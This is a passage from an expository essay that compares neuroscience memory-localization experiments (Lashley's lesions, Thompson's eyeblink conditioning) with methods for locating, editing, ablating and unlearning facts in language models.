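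The laboratory test used teacher forcing, a practice that helps the model answer. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and, for simplicity, each word is one token. A model that starts with "Marie" would probably continue with "Curie" if left alone. Under teacher forcing, the test replaces "Marie" with "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next word, and the model may then get "Conrad" and "Röntgen" right. The score is usually the share of tokens that match, so the model would score two thirds for an answer it would not have given on its own.

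Even a good model scores higher when each token is tested after the correct earlier ones than when it has to write the whole answer itself. If it has a 90% chance of getting each token right in the first case, its expected score on a four-token answer is 90%, but its chance of writing the whole answer correctly is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

Yang and colleagues measured these effects on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions. The table shows how the results for three methods change as the test becomes more realistic. ROME changes weights at a location identified by causal tracing, FT-M trains the model further on the new fact, and GRACE stores edits in an added module.

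| Test (each row adds one change) | ROME | FT-M | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question as in the edit, with teacher forcing and a score for matching tokens | 98.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 80.0% | 3.6% |
| Another model judges the whole answer as right or wrong | 78.3% | 75.1% | 0.3% |
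| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.8% | 0.0% |

The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the changes. Still, the same edited models can look almost perfect or fairly poor, and GRACE goes from nearly complete success to complete failure.

The last change caused the largest drop for ROME and FT-M. The laboratory test cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, which hid whatever came next. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model correctly answered "April 1st", then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Others kept repeating the correct name. These are bad answers for a user, but they are weaker evidence that the edit failed to put the new association into the model. The realistic score measures whether an edit is useful, but a scored completion may better detect an association that the model expresses badly.

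Developers also need to make more than one edit, and an edit that passes a test at first may fail it after later edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, FT-M still succeeded on about 40% of the questions in the realistic test, but the other methods averaged only 9.3%. The models also answered only 21.3% of unrelated questions correctly on average. GRACE left the unrelated answers intact but hardly ever produced the new ones. In a smaller trial with a method called MEMIT, later edits quickly damaged earlier ones.

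### Rewording, translation and consequences

A model could also answer a question correctly because it has linked only that wording to the answer. Yang and colleagues edited models on questions such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and then tested them with rewordings such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" In their realistic test of Llama-2-7b-chat, edits made with ROME succeeded on 58.5% of the original questions and 41.1% of the reworded ones.

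Other tests depart further from the original wording. If a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a researcher can ask about the tower in French, or reverse the question and ask which famous iron tower stands in Rome. The researcher can also ask about facts that should change as a result, such as which country the tower is in and which river is nearby. Researchers call these changes the ripple effects of an edit. A model that says "Rome" but still puts the tower in France and beside the Seine has learned a new answer without updating the related facts.

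Yang and colleagues left consequences out of their evaluation because they regarded them as a matter of reasoning. They have a point, since a model may fail to name the river because it doesn't know which river runs through Rome or because it can't combine two facts. But a researcher can check for both, much as an experimenter checks that a rabbit blinks at the air puff. The model should be able to name Rome's river when asked directly, and to answer the same kind of two-step question about a landmark that nobody has edited. If it passes both checks and still answers "the Seine", the edit is the likely problem. Reversed and translated questions need similar checks, because a model may have learned even an unedited fact in only one direction or be weak in the second language.

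An easy test can exaggerate the success of an edit meant to add a fact, because it helps the model produce the new answer, while a hard test can exaggerate the success of an edit meant to remove one. A model that fails to answer a long question in its own words may still pick the right answer from a list, finish the answer when given half of it, or give it in Spanish. A developer who wants to show that knowledge is gone should therefore include the easiest tests and compare the scores with those of a model that never learned the fact.

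## Removing tissue: Lashley's lesions and the equipotentiality debate

Scientists had been arguing for a century over whether mental functions have specific places in the brain when Karl Lashley took up the question. In 1824 the French physiologist Pierre Flourens proposed that the cortex works as a unit. Friedrich Goltz defended a similar view in an 1881 debate with David Ferrier, who thought that particular areas do particular jobs. Brown and colleagues write that the debate seemed to settle the matter in Ferrier's favour.

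Lashley, a zoologist by training, learned brain surgery from the psychologist Shepherd Ivory Franz. He then measured how much cortex each animal had lost and compared the amount with its performance, which earlier researchers had mostly neglected to do. His former student Frank Beach (1961), in *Karl Spencer Lashley*, remembers him as a theorist who "specialized in disproving theories, including his own".

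### Lashley's procedure

Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, quotes Lashley's procedure for testing whether rats remembered a maze. Lashley published the results in his 1929 book *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*.

1. He trained a rat in the maze, with one run on the first day and five a day after that, until it made ten runs in a row without an error.
2. He left the rat alone for ten days and then retrained it to the same standard, which showed how much it forgot while healthy.
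3. He operated immediately afterwards and destroyed part of the cortex.
4. He waited ten days.
5. He retrained the rat until it again made ten perfect runs in a row, or until it had made 150 runs.
6. After the rat's death he examined a series of thin sections of its brain and used them to reconstruct the lesion on a diagram, which gave its position and its size as a percentage of the cortex.

The final test measures savings. Lashley also ran learning experiments, in which he operated on rats that had never seen the maze and then trained them. These rats had no engram of the maze when he operated, so their slow learning can't show where one had been. It shows only that the remaining brain was worse at acquiring the habit or carrying it out.

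Lashley usually knew roughly how large a lesion he had made, and he might have treated badly injured rats differently without noticing. His only evidence against this bias in his 1926 study of brightness discrimination came from five rats whose lesions he had greatly misjudged in size. Their behavior matched the actual size of their lesions rather than his estimates.

### Correlations for learning and for retention

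Lashley and Wiley collected 22 correlations between lesion size and performance from earlier studies. A value near 1 means rats with larger lesions consistently did worse, and zero means lesion size did not predict performance. The table shows some of these correlations.

| Task | Learning after the lesion | Retention of a habit learned before it |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with eight blind alleys | 0.86 | 0.51 |
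| Maze with three blind alleys | 0.65 | not listed |
| Maze with one blind alley | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Telling light from dark (lesions in the visual area) | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The correlation of 0.86 comes from learning. For retention of the same maze the relation was much looser, and for the simplest maze it disappeared, although Lashley and Wiley considered that maze an unreliable measure. Anyone who cites these mazes as evidence that a stored memory is spread evenly through the cortex is relying on the weaker retention results.

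The visual task shows the opposite pattern. Rats with damage to the visual area learned as well as normal rats to choose a lit compartment over a dark one. But rats that had learned the habit before the operation tended to lose more of it the larger the lesion was. The visual area therefore mattered for a habit formed with the brain intact, even though rats missing much of that area could form the same habit afresh. A researcher who had tested only learning would have missed that role.

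A zero correlation between lesion size and impairment is harder to interpret than a high one because it can arise in two opposite ways. Lashley found that no cortical lesion slowed rats in learning to open a box by stepping on two platforms, once he had allowed for problems with movement. The amount of damage had no effect because the cortex did not seem to matter for the task. The correlation was also zero for pattern vision, but that task depended on one critical area, where a small lesion could do more harm than a large one elsewhere.

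Lashley and Wiley noticed that the correlations fell into two clusters, with 13 above 0.50, six below 0.10 and only three in between. They took this as evidence that the high values were not due to sampling error. The split is also evidence against a single rule for the whole cortex, since the amount of tissue removed predicted performance in some tasks but not in others.

### The study of 127 operated rats

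The earlier studies had used few animals, so Lashley and Wiley operated on 127 rats and trained 60 intact ones for comparison. Each rat learned one of four mazes, which had 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys but otherwise the same plan. Nearly all then learned a fifth maze with eight alleys in a different arrangement. Electrical contacts in the floor recorded errors, and the researchers reconstructed the lesions without looking at the training records. They discarded a few rats, most of them with large lesions, that had not reached the food after 12 to 18 hours in the maze.

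This was a study of learning throughout. In the fifth maze, the average number of errors rose steadily with the size of the lesion:

| Cortex destroyed | None | Under 10% | 10–19% | 20–29% | 30–39% | 40–49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors | 33 | 53 | 143 | 293 | 449 | 964 |

The last figure comes from few animals. Lashley and Wiley fitted the results with the curve

*E* = 38.39 × e^(0.0698*L*)

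where *E* is the number of errors and *L* is the percentage of cortex destroyed. According to this formula, errors double with every additional 10% of the cortex that a rat loses. The researchers attached no importance to the exact form of the curve, but they found no sign of a threshold below which a lesion was harmless. Earlier and smaller studies had suggested one at about 15% to 20%.

The study also contradicted Lashley's own 1929 finding that brain damage made complex mazes disproportionately hard. With the new mazes, normal rats made 5.5 times as many errors on the longest as on the shortest, and brain-damaged rats made 5.6 times as many. The results may differ because the older mazes varied in layout as well as length, or because the rats in the earlier sample had larger lesions.

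Lashley and Wiley tested whether a lesion's location mattered by picking 51 rats whose damage lay mostly in one of four areas. The lesions in each of these four groups averaged about 16% of the cortex.

| Area with most of the damage | Rats | Average errors in the fifth maze | Correlation between lesion size and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 11 | 154 | 0.66 |
| Somesthetic (touch and body position) | 14 | 173 | 0.58 |
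| Visual | 13 | 157 | 0.36 |
| Auditory | 13 | 92 | 0.07 |

Three of the averages are close together, and all four are well above the 33 errors of normal rats. The auditory group, however, made only about half as many errors as the somesthetic group, and its performance did not worsen with larger lesions. Lashley and Wiley thought the difference was probably real but admitted that the statistics were weak. They called their data "inconclusive" on whether the areas were exactly equal. Rats within each group varied so much that even a twofold difference between areas could have been chance, and the similarity of the other three groups does not prove that those areas were equivalent.

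Lesion size only loosely predicted how many errors an individual rat made. Rat 112 had lost 25.3% of its cortex and made 17 errors in the fifth maze after the first run, fewer than the average for normal rats. Rat 114 had lost 25.4% and made 874 errors. Lashley and Wiley listed 14 rats that did far better than their lesions would predict, and could match almost every one with another rat that had a nearly identical lesion and a poor record.

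They considered whether different rats relied on different senses, so that the same lesion would impair some more than others. They doubted it, because depriving a rat of a sense slowed its learning much less than destroying the cortex that serves that sense. This is a fair reply to the simplest version of the idea, but it doesn't show what else those areas contribute or what other harm the lesions did.

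### What Lashley claimed

Lashley summarised his results in two principles. *Mass action* is the claim that impairment depends on how much tissue is lost, not on which tissue. *Equipotentiality* is the claim that, within some area and for some tasks, any part of the tissue can do the work of any other. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* (Berlucchi and Marzi, 2024) restricts equipotentiality to the intact parts of a "functionally specialized area", which may take over from the damaged parts with some loss of efficiency.

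Other accounts omit this limit. *The Influence of "Background Theories"* (Liggieri, 2026), for example, describes equipotentiality as the principle that every area of the cortex is as good as any other for learning and remembering. Lashley's results on pattern vision contradict this version, as does the loss of the brightness habit after damage to the visual area. Thomas, who criticizes both principles, agrees that Lashley never denied that functions can be localized in the brain.

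Lashley was partly responsible for the broader reading. *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (Lashley, 1930) begins with the careful claim that, in some experiments, memory loss was proportional to the extent of the injury and, "within wide limits", independent of its location. Lashley even allows that the cells for a habit might be "widely and uniformly scattered". But he then makes a much stronger claim than his lesions could support when he describes memory as "a property of the total mass of tissue" and rejects the idea that it depends on individual cells at all.

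Lashley reviewed 33 years of work in his 1950 paper "In Search of the Engram", and again drew a limited conclusion about location. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) summarises it as the view that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, and that a memory trace is not an isolated connection between an input and an output. Neither claim denies that engrams exist. Writers often quote his remark that he sometimes felt the evidence led to the conclusion "that learning is just not possible". In the next sentence, quoted in the entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, he concedes that "in spite of such evidence against it, learning sometimes does occur". He was joking about how hard the evidence was to explain.

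### Overlapping groups, deep damage and small samples

In 1929 Lashley had compared brain areas by assigning each rat to the area with the worst damage. Many lesions extended into other areas, so the groups overlapped, and Lashley and Wiley acknowledged that this might have made the groups' averages more alike.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that only the back of the cortex matters for a maze, and that a rat makes ten extra errors for every percentage point of cortex it loses there. Each lesion removes 20% of the cortex. Rats in the "front" group lose 12 points at the front and 8 at the back, and rats in the "back" group lose the reverse. The front group will make 80 extra errors and the back group 120. The front of the cortex contributes nothing, yet the comparison makes it look two thirds as important as the back. With a few animals per group and the usual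 variation between rats, an experimenter might well report no difference.

Large cortical lesions also tend to damage structures beneath the cortex, and that damage could by itself explain why rats with larger lesions made more errors. Lashley checked this in 1929 by leaving out rats with damage to the thalamus, a deep structure that relays signals to the cortex. The correlation between lesion size and errors in learning the eight-alley maze fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. In 1933 Lashley and Wiley excluded rats with significant damage to any of a longer list of deep structures, and again the correlations hardly changed.

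These checks make it unlikely that deep damage produced the whole relation. But the 1933 comparison included rats with slight degeneration in the upper part of the hippocampus, which did not seem an obvious concern before the case of H.M.

### Evidence for special areas in maze memory

Thomas reexamined the data on individual rats from Lashley's 1929 retention experiment. Lashley had concluded that no lesion smaller than 10% of the cortex, wherever it was, caused a significant loss of the maze habit, and that lesions smaller than 15% rarely caused serious losses. Thomas grouped the rats by both the location and the size of their lesions.

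Five rats with lesions of 9.7% to 11.0%, all in the parieto-occipital region towards the back of the cortex, made significantly more errors after the operation than before. Thomas then looked at 13 rats with lesions of 11.6% to 14.9%. The five with clear damage to the parieto-occipital region got worse, as did four whose damage included the parietal area and extended into the frontal or temporal cortex. The other four, with little or no parieto-occipital damage, did not get significantly worse.

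The last result is weak. With four scores before the operation and four after, the lowest probability that Thomas's statistical test can give is 1 in 70, and only if every later score is worse than every earlier one. A group that small could easily have had a real deficit that the test missed. Lesion size also mattered to some extent, since rats with lesions of less than 5% in the same region showed no loss.

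Lashley had seen a hint of the same pattern. Some of his rats made few errors despite losing up to 31% of their cortex, and their lesions had largely spared a common region that included the parietal area. He dismissed this because the region had also escaped damage in many rats that lost the habit. Thomas points out that Lashley's reasoning fails because damage elsewhere can disrupt a habit even if some areas matter more to it than others.

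Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, tested the idea with new animals. They trained 22 rats in a copy of Lashley's maze and followed his schedule of training, rest, retraining, surgery and retesting. Six rats received lesions in the parietal cortex, six in the medial frontal cortex (the inner surface of the front of the brain), and five at the frontal pole (the very front of the cortex), where Lashley had found no effect from small lesions. The other five had a sham operation, in which the surgeons opened the scalp but left the brain intact.

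Rats with parietal or medial frontal lesions made significantly more errors than before. The frontal-pole and sham groups made slightly fewer, probably because they had practised. The parietal lesions covered only 5% to 10% of the cortex, about the same as the frontal-pole lesions, so the amount of tissue removed can't explain the difference between those two groups. This is good evidence that some parts of the cortex matter more than others for remembering this maze.

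The deficits were small compared with those Lashley saw after lesions above 15%, so the amount of damage may still matter. Thomas and Weir gave no percentage for the medial frontal lesions, which lay partly on a surface that Lashley had left out of his measurements. They suggest that the rats may have lost the ability to combine cues from their own movements with cues from the maze. If so, the rats could need these areas to use the memory even if it is stored elsewhere.

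### Hebb's cell assemblies

Donald Hebb joined Lashley in Chicago in 1934 and followed him to Harvard a year later. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* (Brown, 2020) traces how Hebb spent the next 15 years developing a theory that could explain such results while still relying on specific cells and connections. He had faced the same puzzle in the results of human brain surgery. One man had an IQ of at least 160 after losing a prefrontal lobe, and a woman scored 115 after surgeons removed the right half of her cortex.

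Hebb's answer, in his 1949 book, was the cell assembly. When a person or animal repeatedly has the same experience, cells that are active together gradually strengthen their connections and come to excite one another. The assembly they form can stay active briefly after the stimulus ends. *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó* describes how the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó's work on looped circuits gave Hebb a mechanism for this persistence. An assembly's cells can be spread across the cortex and deeper structures, and no single cell is essential.

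Such a trace could produce Lashley's results. Suppose 1,000 specific cells, scattered at random through the cortex, hold a memory. A lesion that destroys 20% of the cortex will kill about 200 of them, wherever the lesion is. This number varies little by chance, and about two thirds of such lesions would kill between 187 and 213. If recall gets worse as more of these cells die, the experimenter will find that the size of a lesion matters and its location does not. Yet the memory depends on those particular cells, and killing 1,000 cortical cells at random would leave nearly all of them alive.

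Lashley had acknowledged this possibility in 1930 but rejected it, partly because rats that learned a habit after a brain injury also remembered it less well when they had less cortex left. But a damaged brain has fewer cells available to form a new assembly, so Hebb's theory is consistent with that result too.

Other experiments undermined Lashley's doubts about specific connections. He once speculated that behaviour might hardly change if someone sliced off the cortex, rotated it 180 degrees and let the severed fibres reconnect at random. Roger Sperry, who worked with him as a young researcher, rotated the eyes of fish and amphibians and cut the optic nerve. Berlucchi and Marzi recount that the nerve grew back and the animals saw the world upside down indefinitely, whatever training they received. The wiring evidently mattered a great deal. Sperry's work concerned vision and movement, not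 memory, but it removed a major reason for thinking that specific connections could not hold an engram.

### Removing layers from a language model

A similar lesion experiment is easy to run on a language model. Each layer adds its output to the running vector, so a researcher can remove a layer by skipping that addition and passing the vector on unchanged. The researcher then tests the model on the same questions it was given before the removal.

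In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring layers in several models. Without further training, the models kept between 72% and 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Changing the first and last layers did the most harm, while changing the middle layers did little. Location therefore matters in these models even when the amount removed is the same.

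Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from language models and then trained the models briefly to repair the damage. Accuracy on question-answering tests barely changed until a large fraction of the layers was gone, up to half in some models, and then fell suddenly to about chance. Over the same range, the repaired models' error in predicting ordinary text rose gradually. Whether damage looks sudden or gradual can therefore depend on the measure, and Lashley might also have found a threshold if he had scored his rats only as passing or failing.

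Some abilities also survive much more damage than others. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin and colleagues (2023) removed individual weights instead of layers. Removing more than about 30% of the weights clearly impaired the models' recall of facts from training, but they could still use information in the prompt after losing 60% to 70%. This is evidence that the two abilities need different amounts of the network, but it does not show which weights hold any particular fact.

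A smooth average curve can arise even when every fact has an exact location. For example, a model with 40 layers might store thousands of facts, spread evenly over the layers. The table shows the average share of facts it would lose if a researcher removed layers at random and the damage had no other effects.

| Layers removed | Each fact needs one particular layer | Each fact needs two layers | Each fact needs either one of two layers |
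|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | 25% | 44% | 6% |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 76% | 24% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 94% | 56% |

In the first case, every fact sits in a single layer, yet the total loss depends only on how many layers the researcher removes, so the result looks just like mass action. The researcher can infer something from the shape of the curve about how many layers a typical fact needs and whether one layer can substitute for another, but only by assuming that facts are spread evenly across layers and that removing a layer does no other damage. Neither assumption holds in real models. For instance, removing the first layer can spoil the processing of almost any prompt, so a model that then fails to place the Eiffel Tower in Paris has not necessarily lost that fact.

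To look for one fact in a model, a researcher has to keep the amount removed constant and vary the location, as Thomas and Weir did with their small lesions. The researcher also has to record the results for each fact separately and check that the model can still answer unrelated questions. A researcher can remove a different layer from each of 40 copies of a model and ask every copy the same thousand questions. Removing one layer at a time may still not be enough, because different sets of layers can often produce the same fact, as Hochman and colleagues found.

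## Telling where a memory is stored from where it is used

Thomas and Weir's small lesions showed that some parts of the cortex matter more than others for remembering a maze, but not whether those parts store the memory. Richard Thompson, an American neuroscientist, came much closer to finding a store by studying a simpler learned response, the rabbit's conditioned eyeblink. This response is still the clearest case of a localised memory in a mammal, although researchers disagree about which part of the cerebellum stores it.

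### The blink and its circuit

In Thompson's standard procedure, a tone lasts 350 milliseconds, and a puff of air hits the rabbit's eye during the last 100. Thompson and Krupa (1994), in *Organization of Memory Traces in the Mammalian Brain*, report that the reflex blink at the puff begins 25 to 40 milliseconds after the puff, while the learned blink at the tone begins at least 90 to 100 milliseconds after the tone starts. The rabbit also learns when to blink, since the learned blink peaks at about the moment the puff is due, even if the experimenter trains the rabbit with a different interval.

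The tone and the puff reach the cerebellum by separate routes, and the command for the learned blink leaves it by a third:

- tone → pontine nuclei → cerebellum
- puff → inferior olive → cerebellum
- cerebellum → red nucleus → motor nuclei → blink

The pontine nuclei, the inferior olive and the red nucleus are groups of cells in the brainstem. Inside the cerebellum, both incoming signals reach the cerebellar cortex and the interpositus nucleus, a small cluster of cells beneath the cortex. The reflex takes a shorter path through the brainstem and does not need the cerebellum.

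Researchers tested these routes with electrical stimulation, which worked in place of the tone when applied to the pontine nuclei and in place of the puff when applied to the inferior olive. Stimulating the olive made the animal blink, turn its head or bend a leg, depending on where the electrode was, and the animal learned to make that movement in response to the tone. Stimulating the interpositus made even untrained rabbits blink, so the path from there to the eyelid exists before any learning.

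### A lesion that abolished only the learned blink

In the early 1980s Thompson's group found that damage to the interpositus on the side of the trained eye abolished the learned blink but spared the reflex. *The Role of the Cerebellum in Classical Conditioning of Discrete Behavioral Responses* (Thompson and Steinmetz, 2009) reports that a lesion of about one cubic millimetre was enough. The rabbits could still learn to blink the other eye, so they could evidently hear the tone and had not lost the general ability to learn. Some animals with lesions continued daily training for up to 12 months, and the learned blink never returned.

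Yet a small lesion in the red nucleus, or a cut through the fibres that connect it with the interpositus, also abolishes the learned blink and spares the reflex. The lesions show that the learned blink needs both nuclei and the fibres between them, but they can't show which of these changed during learning.

Recordings also left it unclear whether the memory was stored in the interpositus or only used there. As a rabbit learned, cells in the interpositus began to fire just before the blink, in a pattern that matched the blink's shape, but cells in the red nucleus and the pontine nuclei developed similar patterns. Switching off the interpositus in trained rabbits eliminated the pattern in the red nucleus, while switching off the red nucleus left the pattern in the interpositus unchanged. The red nucleus was therefore receiving its pattern from the interpositus, which might have received it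 from somewhere else.

### Training with a region switched off

In 1993 David Krupa, working with Thompson, published an experiment that could separate storage from use. The researchers trained rabbits for six days while muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells but leaves passing fibres working, kept one region switched off. They then stopped the drug and continued the training. Other experiments used cooling or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that also blocks fibres. Thompson and Krupa summarise the results:

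| Region switched off during training | Reflex during training | Learned blink during training | Learned blink once the region worked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor nuclei | None | None | Fully developed from the start |
| Red nucleus (muscimol) | Normal | None | Fully developed from the start |
| Fibres leaving the interpositus | Normal | None | Fully developed from the start |
| Interpositus and the cortex just above it | Normal | None | None at first; the rabbits learned as if untrained |

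In the last case, the rabbits showed no savings compared with control animals. They then learned at the normal rate, so the drug had not damaged their ability to learn.

Suppose a region only carries the command from the store to the eyelid. While a drug silences the region, the tone and the puff still reach the store and change it, but the command can't reach the eyelid. The rabbit seems to learn nothing until the drug wears off, and then it blinks like a trained animal. This happened with the red nucleus and the motor nuclei, so the essential engram can't have formed in either. Rabbits with silenced motor nuclei didn't blink even at the puff during training, but they still learned.

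A rabbit trained with its interpositus silenced fails to learn and has to start again afterward. Silencing the region may have prevented the memory from being stored there, or it may have blocked a signal on its way to a store further along.

Experiments that blocked the output of the interpositus help to choose between these explanations. If the interpositus sent a signal to a memory store further along, that signal would have to leave through its output fibres, yet rabbits learned normally with those fibres blocked. Krupa and Thompson (1995), in *Inactivation of the superior cerebellar peduncle blocks expression but not acquisition*, found the same when they blocked the main bundle of these fibres. Thompson and Krupa considered it possible, though very unlikely, that a signal could still travel to some unknown structure and back to the cerebellum through fibres that the drugs missed.

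A region might also help another region store a memory without holding any of it. *Intra-Amygdala Muscimol Injections Impair Freezing and Place Avoidance* describes rats that trained with the amygdala switched off and later showed less fear of the place where they had received shocks. The amygdala might have stored the memory or only strengthened its storage elsewhere. In the rabbits, blocking the output fibres made a supporting role for the interpositus less likely, but the rat experiment had no comparable test.

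The drug in the 1993 experiment spread through about 2% of the cerebellum, including some of the cortex above the interpositus. The result therefore points to a small region that contains both the interpositus and part of that cortex.

### Objections and replies

John Welsh and John Harvey argued in 1989 that lesions of the interpositus weaken blinking in general, and that the learned blink suffers more because it is weaker to begin with. They based this on comparing groups of animals after surgery. Thompson and Krupa reply that reflexes vary greatly between rabbits, so each animal has to be compared with itself before and after surgery. Researchers made that comparison using a puff of air so gentle that the reflex was no stronger than the learned blink, and the result convincingly answers the objection. The lesion abolished the learned blink and left the reflex unchanged.

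Welsh and Harvey also trained rabbits during inactivation, but got the opposite result. The rabbits learned about a tone while lidocaine was blocking the interpositus. But they had already learned to blink at a light, and control animals with the same history also learned the tone unusually fast. Some of the lidocaine had also gone into the lower part of the nucleus, where the output fibres leave, and blocking those fibres doesn't prevent learning.

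James Bloedel and colleagues reported that rabbits still blinked to a tone after losing the cerebellum and the connection to the higher brain. But they left only nine seconds between trials, a schedule on which intact rabbits learned nothing, and had no control groups to show that the blinks were learned. Thompson and Krupa add that even a genuine result would not show where a normal rabbit stores the memory, because a part of the nervous system that can learn a habit alone may not store it in an intact animal. For example, the spinal cord can learn a simple leg movement when it is cut off from the brain, but animals that learn the movement before the cut relearn it no faster afterwards than animals that never learned it.

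In another challenge, Nilaweera and colleagues blocked the output fibres in 2006 and found that rabbits did not learn. Thompson and Steinmetz object that the researchers used much larger doses, which could have reached the interpositus itself, and did not check whether they had. They also point out that learning while the red nucleus is switched off supports the same conclusion without the fibre experiment.

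José Delgado-García's group in Seville objects that the interpositus fires too late to start the blink. López-Ramos, Houdek and colleagues (2018) report in *Timing correlations between cerebellar interpositus neuronal firing and classically conditioned eyelid responses* that the eyelid muscle of normal mice tended to become active before interpositus cells fired, by about 15 milliseconds in one example. They conclude that the cerebellum mainly helps to perform the learned blink. Thompson's group had found that interpositus cells in rabbits fired up to 70 milliseconds before the blink. Thompson and Steinmetz suggest that one earlier study from the Seville group recorded from the wrong part of the nucleus, while *Translational Approach to Behavioral Learning* notes that the groups reporting late firing measured eyelid movement more accurately. The disagreement over timing remains open, but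 late firing doesn't explain why rabbits learned nothing when the interpositus was turned off and learned normally when its output was blocked.

Most of these replies come from Thompson and his collaborators, who were defending their own theory. The case for the cerebellum is still strong, because several inactivation methods gave the same pattern and other laboratories confirmed the lesion's effect.

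### The cerebellar cortex

It is harder to determine whether the cortex of the cerebellum also stores part of the memory. The cortex's output cells, called Purkinje cells, normally inhibit the interpositus. After conditioning, many of them pause when the blink is due, which releases the interpositus and could produce a well-timed command.

Lesions of the relevant part of the cortex have had inconsistent effects. Christopher Yeo's group in London found that the lesions abolished or severely disrupted the learned blink in tests over five days. When David Lavond and colleagues used the same training but continued it for ten days after the lesion, the blink recovered. After very large lesions, the blink often remained but was mistimed. The cortex lies only a few millimetres above the interpositus, so a surgeon can easily damage both.

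Yeo's group then switched off the cortex just after each training session, when the memory was presumably still settling. The rabbits failed to form the memory, although switching off the interpositus at the same stage did not impair learning. But a silenced cortex stops inhibiting the interpositus, and the resulting overactivity might have disturbed a memory stored there. Kellett, Fukunaga and colleagues (2010), in *Memory Consolidation in the Cerebellar Cortex*, therefore switched off both together, and this still impaired the memory. Thompson and Steinmetz cite another researcher's failed attempt to repeat the original effect.

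Two experiments on mice show how much a result can depend on exactly what researchers block. *mGluR1 in cerebellar Purkinje cells is essential for the formation* describes mice trained without a receptor that Purkinje cells use in learning. They learned poorly, and restoring the receptor did not reveal a hidden memory. In an earlier experiment, researchers blocked the signals that Purkinje cells receive from another type of cell in the cortex. Those mice also seemed to learn poorly, but the learned blink appeared quickly once the signals returned. The results appear to conflict, since blocking the signals should also have stopped the receptor from working.

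Thompson and Steinmetz considered the evidence for storage in the interpositus "overwhelming". After reviewing 74 animal studies in *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning*, Gornov, Moulin and colleagues (2026) favour a broader view, in which learning occurs at several levels of the cerebellar circuit, including the interpositus and its neighbouring nuclei. They leave open whether Purkinje cells store the memory, time the blink or regulate its expression. Only three of the studies both manipulated Purkinje cells and measured what happened inside them.

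### Switching off part of a language model during training

A researcher could train a language model on new facts with one component switched off, then restore the component and test the model on those facts. No published study appears to have done this. The experiment would be easy to run, but its results would need a different interpretation from those of similar experiments in neuroscience.

Muscimol keeps a region from sending signals and, as far as the experiment can tell, from learning as well. In a model, a researcher can block the learning alone. Training adjusts each weight *w* in small steps:

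*w* ← *w* − *ηm*(∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here *L* is the model's error, ∂*L*/∂*w* measures how the error changes with the weight, *η* sets the size of the step, and *m* is normally 1. Setting *m* to 0 for every weight in a component freezes the component, so it processes prompts as before but can't store anything new. To switch the component off, the researcher would also remove its output from the running vector.

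The rabbit could learn without blinking because the puff sent a teaching signal straight to the cerebellum. A language model's teaching signal comes from its final answer. If the missing component normally helps to express a fact, training will push the remaining weights to produce the answer without it. The model could then build a detour that it would not otherwise have used. The possible results would mean different things:

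| With the component off | After restoring it | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not give the new facts | It gives them at once | Other weights learned the facts but needed this component to express them |
| The model does not give the new facts | It has no savings | The component stores the facts, supplies the store or supports learning in general |
| The model gives the new facts | It still gives them | The component is unnecessary, at least after this kind of training |
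| The model gives the new facts | It fails | The other weights adapted to the gap, and the restored component interferes |

The researcher could measure savings by comparing the number of training steps the restored model needs to relearn the facts with the number needed by a copy that never saw them.

Freezing a component during training has a similar problem. If a model learns the capital of an invented country with layer 10 frozen, other layers can store the fact, but ordinary training might still have put it in layer 10. Similarly, an isolated spinal cord can learn a movement that an intact animal stores elsewhere.

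### Moving trained weights into an untrained copy

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of detours by letting the model learn normally. They trained four language models on facts about films, including 1,000 invented films with real actors. They then ran hybrids that used the newly trained weights for some steps of a computation and the original weights for the rest. This would be like moving one brain region from a trained rabbit into an untrained one.

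The researchers asked the hybrids to name an actor's co-star, and counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the five most likely. Hybrids that used the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt were nearly as accurate as the fully trained model, while those that used them everywhere else scored close to zero. For some models and sentences, using the new weights at just one of the two places was enough, so the models had sometimes learned two ways to reach the same fact.

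These results concern where in a sentence a model needs its new weights. To find out which weights matter at the last token, Nief and colleagues added a model trained on the same kinds of sentences but not on the tested facts, which let them separate learning the task from learning the facts. Attention needed only the changes from learning the task, while feed-forward blocks in the final layers needed the changes from learning the particular facts. This is some of the best available evidence for separating storage from use in a language model, but it applies to facts added in a short extra round of training, and facts from the original training could be stored elsewhere.

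A similar question arises when new training makes a model forget. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that training a model on new invented people damaged its knowledge of earlier ones within a few hundred steps. The new training might have erased the old facts or only disrupted the attention that retrieves them. Attention patterns stayed stable, which makes disrupted retrieval less likely. A researcher running a switch-off experiment would also need to watch for this damage, since new facts can overwrite old ones whichever component is off.

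Researchers can also put original components back into a model after unlearning to see whether the knowledge returns. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes doing this for ten well-known concepts, restoring five consecutive layers at a time. If restoring a few layers brings a concept back, the rest of the model must have kept whatever else it needs to use that knowledge. These tests examine the weights that training changed, whereas causal tracing examines activations. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing does not reliably show which layers to edit.

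### How much depends on a simple response

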